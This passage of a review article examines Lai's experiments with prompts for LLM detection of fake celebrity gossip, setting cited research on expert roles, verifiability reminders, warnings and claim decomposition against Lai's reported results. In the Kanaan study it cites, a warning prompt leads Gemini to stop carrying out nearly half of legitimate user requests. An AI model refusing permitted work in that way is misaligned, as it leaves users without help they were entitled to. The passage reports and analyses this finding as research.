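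The correction rate also doesn't count articles that the model newly rejects. Lai does not report how many of the 94 articles DeepSeek accepted under P0 it labelled "fake" under P4. In GPT-5.2's pilot, P4 also had a positive correction rate, but the model still rejected more real articles overall.

The test also left out the 1,172 real gossip articles that DeepSeek had accepted in the first experiment and all 379 pieces of hard news. So the 49.7% doesn't show that DeepSeek's false-positive rate halved, even though Lai's abstract describes it as a reduction in false positives of about 50%. We don't know whether P4 narrowed the gap between gossip and hard news, which was the original problem.

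### Did P4 just make DeepSeek more lenient?

Lai tested DeepSeek on 347 fake entertainment articles. It identified 51.3% as fake under P0 and 53.9% under P4, a difference of nine articles that was not statistically significant (p = 0.289).

Recall may have changed even though the result was not significant, but the p-value implies a plausible range from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about seven. Changing the threshold alone by enough to halve the model's false-positive rate would have lowered recall by about 16 points.

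This is the experiment's best evidence that a prompt did something more useful than shift the threshold. It would be stronger if Lai had also measured P4's false-positive rate on an ordinary sample of real articles.

### Was it the expert role?

P4 is a poor test of an expert role because it also tells the model to judge the article solely on its specific claims, which is very close to the instruction in P2. Lai's confirmatory result could look the same even if the role had no effect and the claim instruction caused the entire change.

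P2 is a partial check because it has a claim instruction but no role. According to Lai, it did worse than P4 in DeepSeek's pilot. If it did much worse, the claim instruction probably isn't the whole explanation, but Lai doesn't say how large the gap was. The two prompts also word the instruction differently. P2 instructs the model to find the claims and then assess them, whereas P4 only names the basis for the judgment.

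P4 also asks about the article's factual accuracy instead of whether it is "real or fake", though the reply format still uses those words. This change could make a model stricter, because an honest report with the wrong date is inaccurate without being fake. It could also make a model more lenient, if the word "fake" in the baseline request encourages the model to look for signs of fabrication.

Other research shows that this kind of change can matter. *FramingQA* (2026) finds that models give inconsistent answers about the same fact when one question names the correct answer and another names a wrong one. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) put twenty moral dilemmas to ten leading models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 1.35 million trials, varying the order of the options, the labels on the answers and whether the question asked about approval or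 opposition. The form of the answer biased verdicts widely, but not always in the same way. Neither experiment used news articles, and Lai's baseline names both options, so we can't infer from them which way dropping the question would push DeepSeek's answers.

The role sentence makes the model a fact-checker and also mentions "entertainment journalism". That mention might help by itself, because it presents celebrity news as journalism with professional standards. Testing a prompt that began "You are a fact-checker", with no mention of entertainment, would show whether the specialism matters.

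Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, uses a design that would separate the role from the claim instruction. Xu compares four prompts: a baseline, one with only a role, one with only a task, and one with both. The effect of the role is the difference between the role-only prompt and the baseline, and the effect of the task is measured in the same way. Any remaining difference in the combined prompt is an interaction:

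interaction = effect of both − effect of the role − effect of the task

Xu applied this to the internal activity of three small models rather than to their verdicts. Around the start of the answer, the sum of the separate effects of role and task was close to their combined effect. Using the same approach in Lai's study would require a prompt that adds only the role sentence to P0, and another that adds only "based solely on its specific claims". Testing the changed question as well would bring the total to eight prompts.

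An easier option is to remove one sentence from a successful prompt. *SCRIBE* (2026), in which language models rate how strongly words are associated with semantic properties, tests a version of its prompt that omits only the sentence making the model an expert in such ratings. Performance fell, though less than when the prompt named a property without defining it. An expert role alone can therefore affect performance on a rating task. Lai has no equivalent test for fact-checking.

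After reading the models' reasons, Lai suggests that P4 works best when an error comes from a shallow rule of thumb, and less well when a story concerns intimate private life. The sample was well suited to checking this because P4 had corrected 30 of its 60 DeepSeek errors. But the published table combines all 60, so readers can't see whether the corrected and uncorrected errors differed.

### The claims that P2 never asks the model to write down

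The claim-first prompt, P2, tells the model to identify the claims first, but the reply format allows only a verdict, a score and one sentence, in that order. The model therefore has to answer "real" or "fake" before it has written down any claims. This is a problem because language models of this kind produce text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before, so a list of claims written before the verdict could influence it.

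Lai allowed replies of up to 512 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which is enough for a short list of claims and a verdict, so length was not the obstacle.

Some models can reason privately before they reply, and could list the claims then. GPT-5.2 almost certainly did not reason this way. Lai set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero for every model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when private reasoning is switched off, and otherwise returns an error. For that mode, OpenAI recommends asking the model to outline its steps before answering, but P2 leaves no room for the model to write out its first step, listing the claims.

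It is less clear whether the experiment used private reasoning with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) shows that the company offered V3.2 both with and without it, and Lai does not say which version the experiment used. The temperature setting does not show which version Lai used, because the service accepts a temperature setting in thinking mode, DeepSeek's name for private reasoning, and then ignores it, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, a guide to its later V4 models. If Lai used that mode, P2 may have had a fairer trial on DeepSeek than on GPT-5.2, but P2's results on DeepSeek are missing from the paper.

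Writing the claims down might not have improved P2's results. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, gave three models 500 claims with evidence and had them write a justification either before or after the verdict. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 69.7% with the verdict first and 72.5% with the justification first. Qwen3-8B, which could reason privately in both cases, scored 89.5% with the verdict first and 88.0% with the justification first. These are single runs, and differences of that size could be chance.

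Writing first might even make a model more suspicious. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had two models judge whether answers to medical and scientific questions met set criteria. They compared critiques written before the verdict, critiques written after it, and verdicts alone. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. The judges were harsher when they wrote the critique first, recognising fewer of the criteria that an answer met and more of those that it failed. If the same happened with news, a model that wrote before judging would reject more fake articles and more real ones. But a neutral list of claims is not a critique, so the effect may not carry over.

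Some evidence also favours writing first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation that model judges normally gave before their verdicts. On easy comparisons, their judgments generally became less consistent. On hard ones, weaker models often did much worse, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. We don't know whether a written list would help Lai's models, and P2 doesn't test it.

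P4 uses the same reply format, so its success doesn't depend on a written list of claims either.

### Which conclusions hold?

Of the four new prompts, only P4 has confirmatory support, and only on one model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The test used real gossip articles that the model had already rejected once and rejected again under the baseline prompt. P4 corrected about half of these errors, with no detectable loss of recall on fake articles. Lai's design can't separate the effects of the role, the claim instruction and the new question, so the result applies only to the prompt as a whole.

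Lai concludes that the reminder and the claim-first instruction "do not reliably help". For GPT-5.2, that is a fair summary of a small pilot. For DeepSeek, it rests on a comparison without published figures, and although both prompts did worse than P4, they may still have had some effect. Both are unproven rather than refuted, and no one has yet tested these articles with a claim-first prompt that lets the model write the claims down.

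These gaps are now harder to fill on the same model. In April 2026, DeepSeek reassigned the model names it had used for V3.2 to its newer V4 model and scheduled those names to be retired that July. Anyone who wants to run P1 to P3 on the 249 articles would now need a copy of V3.2 hosted elsewhere and would have to rerun the baseline alongside them.

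## Does telling a model that a subject can be checked change its verdicts?

A verifiability reminder contains no evidence about the article. A model told that divorces appear in court records still can't open those records without search. The reminder can only change what evidence the model assumes exists, and therefore how much weight it gives to not having seen any.

That change could push the verdict either way. A model that answers "fake" because it assumes nobody can check a romance should become less suspicious. But a model that can't search may become more suspicious of an unfamiliar story, because it would expect to have seen a checkable one in its training data. Suppose the model first assumes that romances leave few public traces, so that it would recognise only 5% of true stories and 1% of false ones. Failing to recognise a story is then almost no evidence against it. True stories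 go unrecognised 95% of the time and false ones 99%, a ratio of 0.96, so a story that started with a 50% chance of being true drops only to 49%. If a reminder leads the model to assume that such events usually reach official statements and credible news, it might expect to recognise 60% of true stories and 10% of false ones. The ratio becomes 40% ÷ 90%, or 0.44, and an unfamiliar story drops to 31%. This could be why P1 made GPT-5.2 reject more real articles in Lai's pilot, although the pilot was too small to show it.

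P1 also combines a description of the available evidence with an instruction to ignore the personal subject. Researchers have tested similar sentences of both kinds, but they have more often tested warnings that the text may be wrong.

### Statements about what can be known

Nobody besides Lai seems to have tested a sentence saying that a subject can be checked. The most similar prompt is a knowledge-boundary prompt, which tells the model when its training data ends. It also describes the available evidence, but emphasises what the model can't know.

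Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tested such a prompt on three small open models. The models read short news descriptions and answered "True" or "False". Software negated each real description to produce a falsified version. One set of 2,700 items came from American publications between 2016 and 2020, before the models' training data ended.

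The boundary prompt gave the model its cut-off date and asked for a good prediction about anything later. A second prompt, which the paper calls calibration, allowed "True" only if the model was 100% certain and required "False" if it had any doubt. A third asked the model to label its answer as high or low confidence. The table covers the older news. Each cell gives the share of real items the model accepted, then the share of falsified items it rejected.

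| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 74% / 46% | 48% / 58% | 14% / 97% |
| Knowledge boundary | 65% / 54% | 25% / 87% | 3% / 99% |
| Strict certainty | 39% / 85% | 48% / 56% | 3% / 99% |
| Confidence labels | 80% / 35% | 51% / 68% | 45% / 76% |

Phi-3-mini's acceptance of real news fell from 14% to 3% under both the boundary prompt and the strict prompt, although the paper's text discusses this drop mainly for the strict prompt. The strict prompt's effect is unsurprising because that prompt tells the model to answer "False" whenever it lacks reliable information.

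The boundary prompt gave no such order, yet all three models accepted less real news with it. The cut-off date was irrelevant to these items, which were all older. Part of the reason may be that the prompt also described the test as concerning "futuristic events". A model that took this literally might have treated old news as an unconfirmed prediction.

Alessa and colleagues consider the confidence labels the best of the three methods. With them, Phi-3-mini judged both members of a pair correctly 31% of the time, up from 12%, although its ability to tell real from falsified news (d') fell from about 0.80 to 0.58. It got more pairs right because it had been rejecting nearly everything and the labels moved its threshold (c) from −1.48 to −0.42. Only Llama-3.2-3B's d' clearly improved, from 0.15 to 0.49. All three models were poor at the task to begin with, and today's leading models may handle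 a stated cut-off date more sensibly.

### Instructions to ignore something

The other half of P1 tells the model not to count a story's personal subject against it. This assumes that a model can set aside an influence on its judgment when told to. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with 15 models, and they did poorly.

The models rated how persuasive arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7. Some of the arguments were assertions with no supporting evidence. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1, but gave the same sentence a 6 when "can" was changed to "cannot". Human raters gave both versions a 1. On claims about harmful subjects, the average gap between the negated and original versions ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. DeepSeek-V3.2, the model in Lai's confirmatory test, had a gap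 of 2.51.

Zahraei and colleagues tried four versions of the prompt, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric regardless of whether it agreed. None removed the bias on harmful claims or misinformation. For one version of the open model Tulu-3, the gap on misinformation stayed between 3.07 and 3.41 points under all four.

Explicit instructions to judge independently of belief made the bias worse in 35% to 43% of conditions. If the instructions had no effect, random variation would make the bias worse in about half of the conditions, so these results are better evidence that the instructions did little than that they did harm.

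The models' written reasoning suggests why pointing out a problem may not change their verdicts. Zahraei and colleagues found that in 88% of the cases where a bare assertion scored 5 or more, the model acknowledged that the argument lacked evidence but gave the high score anyway, typically because the claim was generally accepted as true. In those cases, a reminder to look for evidence would have pointed the model to a problem it had already noted.

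Training can create the bias even when there are no facts behind it. The bias therefore need not come from models giving true statements credit for being true, which is a sensible habit even if it breaks the instructions. Zahraei and colleagues showed this with an invented person, Dr Soriel Anvik. After they trained OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising Anvik, its rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6. Training it on 836 critical documents instead produced the reverse pattern. The average shifts were smaller, between about 1 and 1.7 points.

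The bias also appeared in a fact-checking test, in which seven models received a document supporting a claim that contradicted what they had learned. On misinformation, Zahraei and colleagues' measure of how often a model's beliefs overrode the document ranged from 19% for OLMo-3-7B to 90% for Gemma-2-9B. A model that overrode a document supporting misinformation disobeyed the prompt but was right about the facts, whereas a model that distrusts an accurate celebrity news story is wrong about them. If training instilled that distrust in the same way, one sentence in the prompt may be too weak to remove it.

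An instruction to ignore something worked much better in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026). Nguyen and Salim gave ten open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, statements of the form "I believe that X", followed by the question "Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. But when X was false, the models often said no, apparently because they were checking X instead of answering the question.

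Nguyen and Salim then added a sentence that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table shows how often the models answered correctly when X was false. The first row averages the results for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

| How the user stated the belief | No added sentence | Fact-checking required | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four verbs of belief | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
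| "I vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "I am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "I seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

In every row, forbidding fact-checking helped and requiring it hurt. Because the correct answer was always yes, the results may partly reflect the models' readiness to say yes rather than their understanding. Nguyen and Salim controlled for this in a separate experiment by reducing the models' internal attention to the claim, but that method clearly worked on only one of the ten models.

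The two studies used different tasks, which may explain why one instruction worked and the other didn't. Nguyen and Salim's models were answering the wrong question, and the added sentence specified the right one. Zahraei and colleagues' models were already rating persuasiveness, as intended, but their beliefs still affected the ratings. It seems easier to correct a model's misreading of the task than to stop its beliefs from affecting the answer.

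A model could wrongly reject gossip because it misunderstands the task or because it distrusts celebrity journalism. If it takes "fake" to mean "I can't confirm this", a clearer definition might help, like LLMpedia's rule for "refuted". If the problem is distrust, the persuasion results suggest that telling the model to stop won't help much. P1 addresses the distrust but doesn't define "fake".

Nguyen and Salim warn that the instruction against unwanted fact-checking could also suppress corrections that users need. Someone taking notes with an assistant may want it to record a mistaken belief without comment, but if they wrongly believe a medicine is harmless, correcting them is more important than recording the belief. A prompt that makes a model less suspicious of news could similarly cause it to miss fake articles, which would lower its recall on them in Lai's task.

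### Warnings that the text may be wrong

Warnings have the most impressive results of any short reminder. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short medical cases, each with one invented detail, and had doctors check them. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* gives the example of "serum neurostatin", a laboratory test that doesn't exist. Six models responded to the cases, and a response counted as an error if it accepted the invented detail or elaborated on it.

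With ordinary settings, the models made this error in 66% of cases on average. A prompt designed to prevent it reduced the average to 44%. GPT-4o, the best performer, improved from 53% to 23%, so the other five must have averaged about 69% before and 48% after. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference.

Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) describes the helpful prompt as a one-line caution that the input might contain inaccuracies. A model avoided an error if it questioned the invented detail, expressed uncertainty or didn't mention it. But the experiment couldn't detect unwarranted suspicion, because every case contained an invented detail and a model that doubted every laboratory test it read about would have scored perfectly.

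In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues also tested whether models see false assumptions where there are none. They collected 585 questions from imagined cancer patients that rest on a false assumption, and another 150 that doctors confirmed do not. None of the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, corrected more than 43% of the false assumptions. Cautionary prompts, which they improved with an automatic method called GEPA, raised the figure to 80%. But the same prompts led models to wrongly flag false assumptions in 41% of the sound questions, and performance on other medical tests fell by a tenth.

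The two rates give a d' of about 1.07. With the same sensitivity, a model that caught 43% of false assumptions would wrongly object to about 11% of sound questions. If the original false-positive rate was near 11%, the prompt only moved the model's threshold for objecting. If it was higher, the prompt also made the model better at spotting false assumptions. With the prompt, the model wrongly tells patients that their question rests on a mistake in about four in ten cases where the question is sound.

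Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, measured both sides of the trade-off in models' actions rather than their answers. They wrote 196 false notices and paired each with a legitimate one from the same fictional organisation. The notices asked readers to do things like submit a code, pay a fee or go to a new location. Five models first rated a notice's credibility, then received simulated tools and a user's request to act on the notice. In one condition, a 44-word warning came first. It said that urgent deadlines, account checks and fee payments are common in fraud, then advised verifying such claims through an official channel.

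| Model | Acted on false notices: no warning → warning | Acted on legitimate notices: no warning → warning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |

Compared with an unrelated message, the warning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3-14B. But Gemini also stopped carrying out nearly half of the legitimate requests it had previously completed. If we count refusing to act as a "fake" verdict, Gemini's sensitivity (d') fell from 1.78 to 1.43 and its threshold from +0.34 to −0.76. Llama's d' fell from 1.08 to 0.70. Either drop in sensitivity could be due to chance, but neither model showed any sign of becoming more selective about which actions it took.

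Even without a warning, Gemini rejected every false notice about passwords or payments, where the text itself looks like a scam. All of the warning's benefit came from 117 notices about schedules, locations and procedures, where harmful actions fell from 48% to 12%. Gemini had no way to check whether, say, a polling place had really moved, because its tools could only submit forms, make payments, send messages and add calendar entries. It couldn't follow the warning's advice to verify, so it became less likely to act on any notice.

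The models' credibility ratings improved more than their actions. All five models got better at rating legitimate notices above false ones, even Qwen3-14B, which still obeyed nearly every false notice. A prompt can therefore improve a model's stated judgment without improving its actions. For a system that only labels articles, as in Lai's task, the rating results are more relevant than the action results, and they are somewhat more encouraging.

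In a separate part of the study, Kanaan and colleagues asked language models to write misleading stories about recent events, then had other models rate them alongside genuine information. A general instruction to be sceptical lowered GPT-OSS-20B's average rating of the generated stories from 5.80 to 4.45 out of 7, and its rating of genuine information from 6.43 to 5.82. The instruction mostly made the model doubt accurate stories, even though the wider gap between the ratings looks like a large improvement in telling the two groups apart. When two people checked 150 of the generated stories, they classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, eight as misleading and none as verifiably false. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same instruction slightly raised the ratings of both groups.

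Asking a model to rate a message's credibility may work better than giving it a warning. When Kanaan and colleagues left out the rating question, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. On 204 real scams and false claims, including the question reduced Llama-3.1-8B's harmful actions from 92% to 78% and Gemma-2-9B's from 94% to 87%. Both models still completed 97.5% of legitimate requests. These are single runs on two small models, but the question made them more cautious only about the false messages. It prompted them to judge each message without suggesting a conclusion. Lai's task already requires a verdict and a credibility score, so adding such a question would probably help little.

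A prompt meant to add scrutiny can reduce it. MISP-Bench, a benchmark by Jeong, Kim and colleagues, gives models medical and mathematical questions together with a user's wrong answer, faulty reasoning or both. According to Yesil Science's *MISP-Bench* (2026), an account of the work written for a health audience, the researchers tested ten open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,724 questions. Telling the models to verify the user's reasoning before answering helped some and made no difference to others, but four of the ten did worse and became more likely to agree with the user's mistake.

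Yesil Science links the backfire to limited reasoning ability, because a model that can't find the flaw uses the extra steps to justify the user's answer. This fits another result from the benchmark, in which models adopted a wrong answer 78% of the time when it was a common mistake and 39% of the time when it was less plausible. A weak model that checks a plausible argument line by line may find each line acceptable.

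### Why success at adding doubt says little about removing it

Most of these prompts are meant to make models more cautious, but a verifiability reminder is meant to have the opposite effect. The successful warnings also had an advantage that P1 lacks. In Omar and colleagues' cases, the model often already had the relevant information, because it could have detected that "serum neurostatin" appeared in none of the medical texts it was trained on. The warning prompted it to use that information. A model judging an unfamiliar report about Katy Perry's holiday has no stored fact that would settle the matter, so P1 cannot prompt it to use one.

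A warning is also easier to satisfy, because a model can obey "this may be wrong" simply by objecting more often. If the test material is mostly false, the extra objections will usually count as improvements. A model could similarly respond to a verifiability reminder by accepting more articles. GPT-5.2 didn't do this in Lai's small pilot, but that doesn't show that models in general are hard to make less suspicious.

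Laubrock's experiment suggests that models take stated base rates into account, since they were less ready to call a text AI-written when the stated share of AI texts was lower. A sentence such as "most articles from this publisher are accurate" might therefore reduce false accusations more reliably than a sentence about court records, because it indicates how likely the article is to be true. The sentence would need to be accurate, and it would probably also lower recall.

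P1's two sentences also need separate trials. The statement that celebrity events leave records could increase suspicion of an unfamiliar story, while the instruction to disregard the personal subject could reduce it. These effects could cancel out, making the combined prompt appear to do nothing.

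## Does asking for the factual claims first help?

An article's tone and genre come largely from its wording, so a factual claim extracted from it should show less of both. "The fairy tale is over!" sounds like gossip, but "Mara Lind filed for divorce in Los Angeles" could come from a court report. If a model judges only plain statements like the second, the article's excited tone should affect its verdict less.

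Extraction doesn't change the subject, though. The plain statement is still about a celebrity's divorce, and in about a third of the wrong rejections that Lai coded, the model objected that nobody can check claims about private life. Extraction also adds a risk, because a model that checks eight claims has eight chances to find fault with an accurate article.

### One story, step by step

Researchers usually extract claims as part of a longer procedure. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, split the text into claims, search for evidence on each, judge each claim against that evidence, and combine the results. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, divide the splitting into smaller steps. Their prompt tells a model to find what is checkable in a sentence, rewrite it so that it makes sense alone, note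 relationships such as cause or attribution, and then write out the claims.

Here is an invented report to take through the procedure:

> The fairy tale is over! Singer Mara Lind filed for divorce from director Tom Ashe in Los Angeles on Tuesday, citing irreconcilable differences. The pair wed at Lake Como in 2024. Lind wants joint custody of their daughter, and a friend says she is heartbroken.

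| Step | Full procedure | One-line instruction to focus on the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text | The model drops the opening exclamation and lists eight claims: the filing, its place, its date, the stated grounds, the year of the wedding, its location, the custody request and the friend's remark | The model may pick out some claims but doesn't have to list them |
| Make each claim stand alone | "The pair wed at Lake Como" becomes "Mara Lind and Tom Ashe married at Lake Como" | No such step |
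| Find evidence | The system searches court records and news coverage for each claim | The model has only its memory |
| Judge each claim | Seven claims have support, and the search finds nothing about the friend's remark | The model may judge them all at once |
| Combine the verdicts | A fixed rule turns eight verdicts into one | The model weighs the claims in some unstated way |

Lai's claim-first prompt, P2, belongs in the right-hand column. Its poor showing on GPT-5.2 therefore says little about the full procedure.

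### Combining the verdicts

Magomere and colleagues accept a sentence only if every claim in it passes. Suppose a model applies that rule to the whole Lind story, all eight claims are true, and the model accepts each true claim with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Its chance of accepting the article is then:

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

With eight claims per article, an error rate of 5% per claim becomes 34% per article. To lower the article rate to 5%, the model would have to accept each true claim 99.4% of the time. An error rate of 2.4% per claim would produce DeepSeek's 17.5% false-positive rate on gossip.

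A more lenient rule accepts the article if more than half of the claims pass. It almost never rejects a true story, but it misses a common kind of fake, in which the couple and the wedding are real and only the divorce is invented. The table assumes the model spots a false claim 70% of the time.

| Rule | True articles rejected | Articles with one false claim rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All eight claims must pass | 34% | 79% |
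| At least seven must pass | 6% | 22% |
| More than half must pass | 0.04% | 0.3% |

The averaging rule would still catch 94% of stories in which all eight claims were false. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a model that doubts one claim about Lind will probably doubt others. Under the strict rule, it would therefore accept between 66% and 95% of true articles.

Hu and colleagues chose a compromise, the harmonic mean, because a rule based on the lowest score is sensitive to a single mistake by the checker. Each claim gets a score from 0 to 1, and the text passes if the result is above 0.5:

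harmonic mean = number of claims ÷ sum of (1 ÷ score) over all claims

One overconfident mistake can make a long article fail. If seven claims score 0.95 and the friend's remark scores 0.30, the harmonic mean is 0.75 and the story passes. If the remark scores 0.01 instead, the harmonic mean drops to 0.07 and the story fails, although the ordinary average is still 0.83.

Magomere and colleagues may have run into this problem. They measured performance by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to supported and unsupported texts. On long chatbot answers that yielded about 30 claims each, their system scored 59% with the checker they designed it for and 19% with a different one. They attribute the drop to the length of the answers and to the second checker's very confident scores, which produced too many "not supported" verdicts.

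### Does splitting improve fact-checking?

The evidence is mixed. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites two earlier systems, ProgramFC and SAFE, in which splitting statements into separate facts improved results. But in *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting barely helped GPT-4, then a leading model, check statements against documents. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and unsupported statements, rose from 75.3% to 75.6%. Splitting changed the scores of seven specialised checkers by between −3.3 and +1.2 points. A typical statement contained two to four facts, so splitting also required two to four times as many checks. Rewriting statements to stand alone did not improve GPT-4's score.

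Hu and colleagues explain such differences as a trade-off. Simple claims are easier to judge, but splitting introduces mistakes, and every additional search can return misleading material. In their simplified model:

gain = A(parts) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e)

A is the checker's accuracy on the parts or on the whole text, E is the error that splitting and repeated searching add, and e is the error from a single search. Suppose E is 10% and e is 2%. If a weak checker gets 70% of whole texts and 85% of parts right, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 69% to 77%. But splitting lowers overall accuracy from 88% to 84% for a strong checker that gets 90% of whole texts and 93% of parts right.

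Their experiments broadly fit this pattern. On single sentences from Wikipedia, a strong checker from the MiniCheck family had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% without splitting and between 71.1% and 76.8% with three splitting prompts. A weaker checker, AlignScore, improved from 54.8% to 56.9% with the best of the three. On longer ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini rose from 65.3% to 67.3% with one splitting prompt but fell to 57.9% with another.

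The effect of splitting a text into claims also depends on the text's length. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o split texts of one to nine sentences into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. Lai's gossip articles are probably long enough for moderate splitting to help, but Lai's models may gain less because they are much stronger than the checkers Hu and colleagues tested.

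### How splitting can damage a true report

Hu and colleagues looked at cases in which the checker was right about the whole text and wrong after splitting. They found four kinds of error, all of which could happen to the Lind story:

- **Lost context.** The model drops "a friend says" and keeps "Lind is heartbroken", a claim about a feeling that no court record could confirm.
- **Ambiguity.** "She filed on Tuesday" doesn't identify the person or the week.
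- **Over-splitting.** The list fills up with claims such as "Tom Ashe is a director" and "2024 is a year", each of which is another chance to fail.
- **Altered meaning.** "Filed for divorce" becomes "divorced", which is false until a court grants the divorce.

A model could correctly reject "Lind and Ashe are divorced" and still be wrong about the article if it misstated the article's claim when extracting it. Its reasons would look sensible because the error came before the check.

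The prompt used to split an answer into claims affects which errors occur. FActScore, which aims for the smallest possible facts, split claims too finely far more often than VeriScore. VeriScore, which keeps only checkable claims, left out context more often. Having a model review its own list for these errors helped the weaker method most. On the ChatGPT answers, balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0% for FActScore and from 67.3% to 68.3% for VeriScore.

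In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) applied several methods of splitting text into claims to the same computer-written biographies. One method produced an average of 42.3 claims per biography that were supported by the original text, and another produced 20.0. The same biographies also received different factuality scores depending on the method.

### Fitting the splitter to the checker

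Checkers differ in the size of claim they handle best. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, found that one checker was most confident about single facts and another about claims that combined four facts. They trained a small program to decide whether to split each claim further, rewarding it when the checker became more confident.

On claims from the search service PerplexityAI that combined two or four facts, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points. On four-fact claims from ChatGPT, accuracy fell with all three checking methods. When the checker retrieved evidence, for example, accuracy was 65% with the trained program, compared with 81% to 89% with four older splitters. Lu and colleagues suggest that the ChatGPT claims were too hard for the checker.

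A change in the checker's threshold for accepting claims could also explain both results. With one checking method, all four older splitters scored exactly 83.5% on ChatGPT's four-fact claims, and three of them scored 39.2% on PerplexityAI's. Identical scores suggest that the checker was giving every claim the same verdict. That verdict was probably "false", because a claim passed only if all its parts did. If so, most of the ChatGPT claims were false and most of the PerplexityAI claims were true. A splitter that only made the checker accept more claims would then score worse on the ChatGPT claims and better on the PerplexityAI claims, as happened.

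Magomere and colleagues trained their splitter to produce well-formed claims as well as correct verdicts. The table averages six tests.

| Splitter | Claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| Lu and colleagues' trained program | 1.7 | 65.9% |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| Magomere and colleagues' prompt, no training | 7.8 | 69.2% |
| The same prompt with training | 8.1 | 71.8% |

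The detailed prompt outperformed VeriScore's only after Magomere and colleagues trained the model that used it. Someone who can change only the prompt would therefore probably get worse results than those in the bottom row.

The two systems also differed greatly in suspicion, which the averages don't show. On long answers from Microsoft's Copilot, the checker using Lu and colleagues' program rejected 6% of accurate answers and 8% of inaccurate ones. With Magomere and colleagues' splitter, those rates were 39% and 50%. Both systems were poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones (d' = 0.13 and 0.28), but the threshold for rejecting an answer was much lower with the splitter (c = 0.14, compared with 1.47). Splitting may not be the only cause, because the two systems used different checkers. But the splitter's checker judged about 31 claims per answer, compared with about two for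 Lu and colleagues' program, so it had more chances to object.

Splitting a text into claims also seems to help only when each claim has its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 claims, and people marked the passages relevant to each. Qwen3-14B's macro-F1 in judging the rumours rose only from 56.4% on unsplit rumours to 62.7%, even when the model received the claims, the matching passages and the correct verdict on every claim. Without the correct verdicts, the score fell to 54.9%, lower than on unsplit rumours. On another dataset, MMM-Fact, listing the claims and repeating all the evidence after each one lowered the score by 6.7 points.

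Akhter and colleagues conclude that a checker does less harm by abstaining on a claim than by getting it wrong. That seems right, but their results barely support it. When they used predicted verdicts on the claims instead of the correct ones, the score was 58.4% with a predictor that abstained on 35% of claims and 59.6% with one that abstained on 16%.

### Putting the evidence before the verdict

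None of these experiments tested whether splitting reduces a bias against a genre or style. The closest test comes from Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, who studied language models that choose the better of two summaries. They wanted to know whether irrelevant cues, such as a label saying who wrote a summary, changed the choice. Their remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

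1. The model writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes the passages that support each note. It may not give a score or a verdict yet.
2. The notes are now fixed. Using only them, the model scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. The scores determine the ranking, and the model's explanation must refer to the fixed notes.

Tapwal and colleagues compared this with a prompt that asked directly for a verdict and another that listed the same four criteria without fixing any evidence. The ranges cover five open models with seven to nine billion parameters.

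| Test | Direct verdict | Criteria named | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called equivalent summaries a tie | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Changed verdict when the true labels replaced false ones | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
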